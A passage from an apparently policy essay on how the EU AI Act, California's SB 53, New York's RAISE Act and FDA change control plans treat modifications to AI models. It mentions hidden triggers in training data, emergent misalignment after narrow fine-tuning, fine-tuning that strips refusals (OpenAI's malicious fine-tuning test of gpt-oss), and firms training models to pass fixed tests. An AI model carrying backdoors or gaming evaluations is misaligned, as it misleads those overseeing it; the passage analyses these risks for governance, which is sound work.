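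Most companies do not hide triggers in their own models, but they may get training data in which someone else has hidden them. Even without hidden triggers, safety test results vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated safety evaluations of fine-tuned models with trivial changes to the procedure and found surprisingly large differences in the results. A company that tests a model only once before and once after fine-tuning may therefore see a decline in safety that is only noise, or miss a real one.

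If a modified model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand replies, a tester needs about 3,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer. Generating them takes little computing, but someone also has to choose questions that can trigger the failure.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies patterns of internal activity in misaligned models that are linked to their misaligned behaviour. Checking for these patterns could help a developer notice a problem that its test questions had missed. But customers who use a model through an online service usually can't see its internal activity, so only the provider could do this check. The paper also reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a misaligned model, so a repair can be as small as the change that caused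 the damage.

Retesting is still worthwhile. A retest with a broad set of questions, several runs and a comparison with the unmodified model would probably have caught the weakened refusals in the Alpaca experiment and the misaligned answers after training on flawed code, but it would have been much less likely to catch the hidden triggers.

### The case for the threshold

One advantage of the one-third rule is that a firm can work out from a few numbers, before it starts training, whether it will cross the threshold. It can find out whether a model's behaviour has changed only after training, using tests that experts disagree about. The Commission's web page presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. Thousands of small firms fine-tune models to write in a house style or sort customer messages, and few of them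 have lawyers or safety researchers.

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who run or advise businesses that use AI, dispute that the threshold is practical. They argue that modifiers may find the computation difficult to measure, especially without information from the original provider. This criticism is fair for a firm near the threshold, but the arithmetic shows that the precise figure makes no difference for almost everyone else.

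Defenders of the rule can also point out that models cause harm through their uses, and that Article 25 still makes a company responsible as provider if it turns a general system into a high-risk one. A hiring tool that contains a fine-tuned model will therefore need an assessment of the whole tool, however little training the company gave the model. This is a good argument for hiring and credit, although those duties don't start until December 2027. It doesn't apply to uses outside the high-risk list, such as a general chatbot or a coding assistant.

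Hacker and Holweg illustrate the gap with an organisation that fine-tunes a very capable model on hate speech to make a chatbot. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so Article 25 doesn't apply. If the organisation doesn't count as the provider of the modified model, the Act doesn't require it to evaluate the new risks. In Hacker and Holweg's reading, the original provider wouldn't have to either, because it didn't do the fine-tuning, so nobody would have to carry out the safety evaluations.

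Lawyers disagree about who is responsible below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that, by implication, the original provider remains responsible for compliance even though someone else modified the model. An original provider could reasonably object. The Commission reasons that a provider can't foresee the effect of a modification above one third, which suggests that it can foresee the effect of smaller ones, but the bird-name experiment makes that difficult to believe.

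Orrick sees an exception if the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. Hacker and Holweg agree, and would apply the exception even to a company that offers a model only to its own staff as "PromptCompany-GPT". They think a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" would not trigger it. This condition is easy to check but unrelated to how the model behaves.

### What firms do in the meantime

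Endal and colleagues describe two approaches a firm can take. A cautious firm assumes that any adaptation might make it a model provider and records what it changed, even though the law may not require this. A pragmatic firm assumes it is a provider only if it has clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or has crossed the compute threshold. The pragmatic approach takes less work, but the firm may need a stronger justification if an authority asks.

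One of their cases is an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It writes its own prompts, connects the chatbots to customers' internal documents and sells the system under a new name. It decided it had changed too little to be a model provider, but it still documents the system cautiously. The law firm CMS reaches a similar conclusion in *General-purpose AI models*. It says that a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and sells a product under its own brand is only the provider of an AI system, provided the fine-tuning doesn't materially alter the model and stays well below the threshold. Branding a product that contains a model is apparently less likely to make a company a model provider than branding the model itself, but many customers would struggle to see the difference.

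The second case is Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform builds AI agents for banks and insurers. It does not train models on its clients' data, and it excludes high-risk uses. With a law firm's help, it concluded that it generally acts as a distributor. Its agents can still act on their own. That ability comes from tools and prompts, which need no training, so the compute rule is irrelevant to it.

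Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Endal and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how a firm that substantially modifies one of these models should fulfil its own duties in the meantime, when the original provider may not yet have to supply the documentation the firm needs.

The Commission may still change the numbers, as it has committed to reviewing the guidelines as technology and the market develop. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities. If the review changes the 10²⁵ figure, the fallback for models with systemic risk will change too.

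### The test that Hacker and Holweg propose

Hacker and Holweg start from a scale of ways to customise a model, from least to most intrusive:

1. using the model as supplied and changing only the prompts
2. adjusting settings such as "temperature", which controls how varied the answers are
3. retrieval, in which the system looks up a firm's own documents and gives the model the relevant passages
4. custom assistants, which combine instructions with retrieval
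5. fine-tuning
6. distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one

The compute threshold does not apply to the first four because they involve no training. Examples include connecting a model to a new collection of documents or telling it to deceive people.

They then compare three approaches to deciding which changes matter. A purely risk-based rule would treat every fine-tuning run as substantial unless the firm showed through thorough testing that the risks had not materially changed. This fits the Act's logic, but many small firms couldn't do the testing. The Commission's approach treats small changes as insubstantial, which is simple but misses some dangerous ones. They reject the idea that a small dataset makes a change safe, citing research on emergent misalignment.

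Their own proposal combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A firm becomes a provider if it crosses the compute threshold, unless it has extensive evidence that the change is not substantial. It also becomes a provider if the scan shows that the modification brings major risks. They think a scan would usually clear fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data, but not on data with a known strong bias, such as skewed demographic data for a housing or car insurance chatbot. They do not regard these chatbot uses as high-risk under the Act.

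Whether a change made without training turns a firm into a model provider depends on the content of the change. A system that retrieves passages from an ordinary company archive would not make the firm a provider, but one that retrieves from the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. A new system prompt would not normally count as a substantial change, unless, for example, it told the model to produce hate speech. If a maintenance assistant gives workers outdated instructions because someone connected the wrong manuals, Hacker and Holweg would leave the matter to liability law because the fault is in the surrounding system, not the model.

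They would also give a modifier the basic duties of a model provider if the modification significantly increased any risk relevant to the Act, and the heavier duties only if it increased systemic risk. The original developer would test the base model on general benchmarks, and the modifier would test the modified version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can give both versions the same request to see whether a harmful answer comes from the original or the modification.

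This test covers changes that the compute rule can't detect and, like the machinery rules, requires the modifier to consider harm. Its weakness is that the modifier has to predict that harm. A scan would probably stop fine-tuning on hate speech, because the data is plainly dangerous. It would very likely allow fine-tuning on the bird names, and it might well have allowed Alpaca, whose examples looked like an ordinary way to make a model more helpful. The modifier also does the scan itself and has a financial reason to find no major risk, like a factory that decides whether its own change to a robot cell is substantial.

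A short before-and-after test would partly address that weakness. Any firm that changes a model's weights could run the original and modified versions on the same fixed questions, including some unrelated to its business, and keep the results. For a small model, this might take an afternoon. The firm would not have to become a provider, and whether the full duties applied could depend on the results. But somebody would have to write the questions and replace them regularly, or firms could train their models to pass.

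## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

A firm that tests its own modified model can choose easy questions, or lower the pass mark after seeing the results. In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can commit themselves in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, the tests each new version must pass and the results it must reach. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the device. If a later version passes, the maker can release it without going back to the FDA.

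### The older rule

Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval instead. A third procedure, De Novo, is for new kinds of lower-risk device that have no predicate.

After a 510(k) clearance, the maker needs a new one if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. A device with premarket approval needs a further application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies. The maker judges each change, and if it decides that a cleared device doesn't need a new submission, it records the change in its own files. A factory that has altered a robot cell makes a similar judgement, although under the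 American device rule a major change in intended use can by itself require a new clearance.

This suits a device that changes every few years. But software that reads lung scans may improve each time its maker retrains it on scans from new patients, and each retraining could change its accuracy enough to need a submission. The maker then has to submit often or leave hospitals with an older version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the FDA's 2019 proposal for change plans to this problem.

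Congress gave advance approval of device changes a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. Section 515C covers many kinds of devices, but the FDA wrote its first final guidance for those that use AI. It published that guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, apparently the latest version. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may propose another approach that meets the law. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the general guidance, for devices without AI, among those the FDA wanted to finish in 2026.

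### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the maker's plan, the description of modifications, lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA advises makers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of data to improve accuracy, accepting the same signal from a new source such as another company's scanner, and improving results for a group of patients within the approved population. The maker also states how often it will update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider automatic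 updates but suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the device.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It has four components:

- how the maker will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data
- which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt a retraining
- the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks
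- how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

The alarm software's false alarm rate has to fall significantly. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent previous version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what all of them do together. It does this before making any of the changes, but the assessment covers only those in the plan. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act don't require makers to assess the combined effect of changes.

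The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the device's labelling to tell users that a plan exists and, after each update, what changed and how the device now performs. A hospital may never get such notice when the supplier of an ordinary AI assistant alters the model.

### What a maker cannot plan

Section 515C requires a device to stay within its intended use after every planned change. A device that went through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA generally wants the device to stay within its indications for use too, which are the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. The agency finds most changes to the indications hard to assess in advance, but might accept a narrow one, such as naming an additional compatible device.

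In another of the FDA's examples, software helps primary care clinicians assess photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows the maker to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet minimum specifications. The maker needs a new submission to use images from a heat-sensing camera. It also needs one to offer the software directly to patients, because the plan doesn't deal with the risks of patients using it by themselves.

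Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. If the maker of the alarm software retrains it and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In an FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings had to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in the plan.

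If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can, for example, seize it or seek an injunction. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August 2025 version.

### One device and its update

Fibresolve is AI software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route together with a plan for future changes, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker updated it under that plan. The model is locked, which means it doesn't learn while in use and changes only when its maker releases an update.

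The maker had to choose a type of change the plan allowed. It divided the data so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, since a model could otherwise score well by recognising patients it had already seen. It then retrained the model and evaluated it on the locked test set. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The maker also had to show that results for subgroups of patients were not worse than the previous version's by more than an allowed margin.

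As an invented example of such a limit, suppose a device detects 90 per cent of cases and its plan allows a loss of at most 5 percentage points. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for any new version must therefore be above 85 per cent. A new version that detects 352 of the 400 cases in the test set, or 88 per cent, fails because its interval runs from about 84.8 to 91.2 per cent. With the same 88 per cent detection rate on 1,000 cases, the interval would have started at about 86 per cent and the version would have passed. The maker therefore has to choose a large enough test set when it writes the plan.

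When a version fails, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release the change, so hospitals keep the version they have. The maker may test again only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted scans. Without this restriction, it could keep drawing new test sets until the version passed. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 85 per cent has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one test, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. The maker can still submit the failed version to the FDA through the ordinary process.

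The subgroup check described for Fibresolve compares each update with the previous version, so small losses could add up over several updates, as they could in a hiring tool. Comparing each update with the original version as well, as the FDA advises, would catch this.

Section 515C protects against a similar decline from one product to the next. It lets a maker seeking 510(k) clearance compare its device only with the version of the predicate that the FDA cleared or approved, not with versions changed under a plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after it has gone through its own submission.

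### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, as reported in Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that makers with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, so the barriers remain unidentified. Makers may hold back because they have to know which changes they want, and how to test them, before they have sold the device. Many small software updates also need no plan because they fall below the threshold for a new submission.

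Other counts don't match. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024 (17 per cent) had plans, including 15 radiology devices. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans in total, 22 of them from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, which may explain the mismatch. The preprint also counted 170 devices of all kinds with plans, including those without AI. All the counts suggest that plans are still uncommon, but the exact share is uncertain.

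The public can see only part of what the FDA approved. Dabek and colleagues found that public information for 72 per cent of the plans included all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for notifying users. Among devices with notification arrangements, 70 per cent relied on labelling or instructions and 30 per cent on writing to users directly. The radiology preprint scored public documentation from 0 to 8 and found an average of 5. None of the summaries included continuous monitoring of performance or a predefined level of decline that would prompt retraining. The confidential plans may contain these details, but a hospital choosing between two devices couldn't use them to compare the devices.

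These studies count the plans and measure what the public can read about them, but they don't show whether devices with plans improve faster or fail less often than devices without them.

### What "foreseen or planned" could mean for a machine

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification, but the definition doesn't specify how thorough the planning has to be. The AI Act's exception for predetermined changes has the same gap, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The FDA's predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are the most developed model for filling it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised principles for such plans in August 2026, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

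An integrator could write the same kind of plan for the robot cell that stacks cartons. One entry might allow the factory to raise the arm's speed to 2 metres per second. Under the protocol, a technician would measure the stopping time with the arm stretched out and fully loaded, and would keep the old speed if a person walking through the gate could reach the arm before it stopped. The example cell would fail this test until someone moved the gate. The impact assessment would cover the effect of the higher speed if the factory also starts handling sheet metal.

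A plan like this would avoid arguments over whether a vague sentence in the handbook meant the integrator had foreseen the change. A factory could also carry out the test without rehiring the integrator. But the integrator would be approving its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before relying on it. Robot cells also vary so much that a regulator would struggle to review a plan for each one.

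### Where plans would and would not fit general-purpose AI

A plan works best when a maker updates its own product for a single purpose. A vendor of a hiring tool could list monthly retraining in its plan, set a minimum ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates, and promise not to release a version that falls below it. Testing whether the tool chooses good applicants is harder, because employers have no way to establish who should have got the job that compares with the reference standard used to check a lung diagnosis.

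Advance approval works less well when the product depends on another company's model. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* notes that a change plan requires a documented training and update process, which suppliers of closed models available only through an online interface often don't disclose. The device maker can stay on a fixed version until the supplier retires it, and can write strict tests for a replacement. But it can't describe the replacement's training data or explain what changed, so it would have to leave much of the protocol blank. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan doesn't permit unrestricted model replacement.

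The FDA's arrangement fails when outsiders make the changes, because its plan binds the manufacturer, which controls the training, runs the tests and can refuse to release a version that fails. A developer that has published its model's weights can do none of this for the versions other people make. It could publish a plan for them to follow, similar to an arm maker's payload limit, that allows fine-tuning on customer letters, for example, if the modified model passes a given set of tests. But they would have no duty to run the tests. The tests would also have to cover far more than customer letters, because fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names showed that harmless-looking data can change its behaviour in other areas.

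The FDA can approve future changes to a device partly because its intended use stays the same, so the original targets for sensitivity and specificity still apply. This approach is also harder to use for a general assistant, which has no fixed purpose and whose required performance cannot be described by a short list of figures.

### The FDA on devices built on general-purpose models

The FDA has begun to consider these problems but has not settled them. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription devices that a clinician oversees, and to separate medical devices more clearly from general wellness products. The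 second distinction matters for repurposing because a chatbot that offers company and one that treats depression may use the same model.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) acknowledged that these devices may bring risks that traditional software and earlier AI devices do not. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such systems accept open-ended requests, do several tasks and can answer similar questions differently.

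Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a risk framework with two scales. The first runs from giving information, through recommending an action, to acting with or without supervision. The second concerns the consequences of a wrong output, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A framework like this could trigger reassessment even if the model hasn't been retrained. For example, if a hospital assistant that drafts prescriptions gains a tool for sending them to the pharmacy, it moves up the first scale even though its weights are the same.

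*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, on subjects including a "competency-based approach" to evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards, and AI agents. The paper also raises the idea of a master file for a foundation model, in which the model's developer would give the FDA information that device makers could refer to in their own submissions. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

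The division of work resembles the one between an arm maker and an integrator. A master file could partly solve the problem of closed models, because the FDA could see information that the supplier won't show its customers. But if the supplier's test results went only to the FDA, the device maker would still have to find the model's limits by testing. The supplier would also need to update the file whenever it changed the model, and the device maker would need to know about each change.

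The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports the two scales but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that by November 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The paper does not change policy, so a maker that wants a change plan for a device built on a general-purpose model must still keep every planned change within the device's intended use.

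## What developers must do when their own released model changes

A device maker with an approved change plan has promised to run particular tests before releasing a new version, but the developer of a general-purpose model has more freedom. The developer can retrain a released model, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer before answering, often while customers keep using it under the same name. California, New York and the European Union now have rules for such changes, and all of them let the developer make the first decision about whether a change matters.

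### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley's article *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. The act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

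A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer, meaning one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

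Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An update that makes a model give worse medical advice could harm many people one at a time and never appear in a catastrophic risk assessment.

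SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to write a framework, so outsiders can't see how they make that decision.

A large developer must comply with its framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its trigger shortly before a big update. By contrast, a medical device maker usually needs a new FDA submission to change its plan.

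*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving open which changes trigger the requirements, since lawmakers could have listed a few that always count, such as giving a model the ability to run code.

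Nobody has to approve the transparency report, and it can come out on the day of the release. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so changes to a model they use only internally don't require one. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

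### How later training counts towards the threshold

Under SB 53, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of further training. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so a model that the law did not cover at release has become a frontier model.

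The law is less clear if another firm does the further training. The combined total is the same, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used that much computing power to train the model, and the second firm has used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations. On a literal reading, neither firm is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third threshold for modified models leaves a similar gap.

An ordinary customer that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold uses a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so it is very probably not a frontier developer either. But if the customer uses the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer hosts the modified version and makes it available. That could count as releasing a substantially modified version, depending on the framework's terms on fine-tuning for customers.

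### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's, on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same trigger and compute count as California's law and also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows that this wording was unchanged in October 2026.

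New York differs mainly in enforcement. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties also apply when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The statement mostly covers the company's identity and owners, so changing a model does not by itself require a new statement.

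The new office can adopt rules to implement the law and might use them to define "substantially modified". California's version leaves that definition to developers' frameworks alone. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that a similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

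### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is much more specific about change. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, the provider carries out a full risk assessment and writes a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable and must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

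This list resembles the payload and reach documentation an arm maker gives an integrator, but it goes to the AI Office rather than to the companies building on the model. The provider publishes only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been materially undermined. Examples include:

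- one of the listed conditions has come about
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong

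Unlike the Commission's compute threshold for modifiers, the list covers changes that don't alter the model's weights. Suppose a provider releases a model in January and, without further training, lets it run programs on users' computers from March. The model's mistakes can now directly affect those computers. If that is a material change, the provider must complete a new full assessment before it releases the feature. If the provider did not cause the change, as when customers find a new use for the model, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the assessment.

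A full reassessment is expensive. The provider may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but it normally has to involve independent outside evaluators, and under the code at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. A company that releases updates every few weeks has a strong incentive to decide that a change isn't material. The code partly offsets this incentive with lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies in its framework. These points may be based on time, the amount of training, or access to tools and users. If a test shows something unexpected, the provider widens the assessment. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent intermediate step.

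The provider must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, which should catch a series of small changes. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The last exemption allows minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The code does not specify whether a model exempted on this basis can then serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases could still add up.

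The AI Office receives an updated report within five business days after the provider approves it, so the changed model may already be on the market by then. If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The code also suggests that companies give the job of monitoring risk to a senior manager who isn't responsible for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a checklist for dividing up these roles. Separating them could make it harder for a product team to approve its own update without careful review, though everyone involved still works for the same company.

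Under the code's transparency chapter, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website, the provider must update its documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years. If a company that builds on the model requests necessary further information, the provider should normally answer within 14 days. The chapter sets no notice period for changes to the model.

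### The triggers that developers set themselves

SB 53 and the code both rely on the developer's own framework, so its wording matters a great deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and commit each company to testing whether its models are approaching those thresholds.

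OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and some changes to existing ones. It applies to a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports on the model's abilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Publishing the weights counts because it changes what other people can do to the model, even though the model itself stays the same.

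The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set numerical thresholds. A model needed a full assessment if its "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, had risen at least fourfold in the areas of risk since the last assessed model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The second condition added up small changes, which the EU's rules on machinery and high-risk systems don't do. Outsiders can also easily check a limit based on time, whereas they can't measure effective compute. Both companies wrote these triggers voluntarily and can revise them, although California now requires them to publish any material revision and the reason for it.

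### Testing for changes that other people will make

Machine makers have to consider foreseeable misuse. For a published AI model, the closest equivalent is foreseeable modification. A little fine-tuning is enough to remove most of a model's refusals, so a developer that publishes weights should expect someone to do it.

The code of practice requires safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider releases the model. The provider's evaluators must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which can mean fine-tuning it themselves and giving it tools. The provider must allow a safety margin for improvements to the model after the assessment and for safeguards that fail.

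The difficult step is deciding how capable a modifier to plan for. The code describes the attackers who might steal model weights as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no similar description of a fine-tuner, so a developer could test against an amateur with a laptop and report that its safeguards held.

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained it on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a programming environment. They then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

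The modified model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. Compared with open-weight models that anyone could already download, it was at best slightly better at biology and did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The method is like measuring a robot arm's stopping distance with the arm fully extended and loaded. It comes closer to finding a model's limits than testing the model as shipped, but the study shows only how far one skilled team got with 2025 methods. Because the weights will still be available, a later team with better methods or more money might get further.

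The comparison with other open models is also disputable. It is a sensible way to check whether publication gives attackers anything they don't already have, but if every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release passes while the total danger grows. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed level of risk protects better against this, provided that the company doesn't change the level.

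The study also covered only deliberate misuse in two fields, not accidental changes such as the odd behaviour that followed fine-tuning on outdated bird names. A developer could look for some accidental changes before release by fine-tuning its model on a range of ordinary datasets and checking for unintended effects, but it could never cover all the data its customers might use.

### Hosted models and published weights

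A developer that keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service has many more chances to catch a bad modification than one that publishes the weights.

| What the developer can do | Hosted fine-tuning | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Yes, before training starts | No |
| Test the modified version | Yes, before the customer can use it | Only if someone shares it |
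| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only in its own products |
| Withdraw a dangerous version | Yes | It can delete its own download page, but not existing copies |

Screening has limits even on a hosted service. A filter can reject openly harmful examples, but it would probably pass harmful data that looks innocent, and a test after training could miss a hidden trigger. The developer also sees little of the product around the model. It may know that a customer fine-tuned on job applications, but not whether a recruiter checks the results. Its great advantage is that it can switch off a dangerous version that gets through, and its logs may show who used that version and for what.

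Once weights are public, most of the code's duties become hard to carry out. The duty to protect weights against theft ends when anyone can download them. The code lists recall among a provider's options, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. A maker of robot arms knows its first customers and can write to them about a fault. The publisher of a model can watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse and release a safer version, though users may choose not to install it.

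The developer therefore has to do nearly all its checking before publication. Under the code, it has some intermediate options, such as first offering the model through its own service, watching how people use it and publishing the weights later. Publishing the weights also has safety advantages. A hospital that has downloaded a model keeps the version it tested until it decides to switch, and outside researchers can examine the model's internal activity.

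### Who should be responsible

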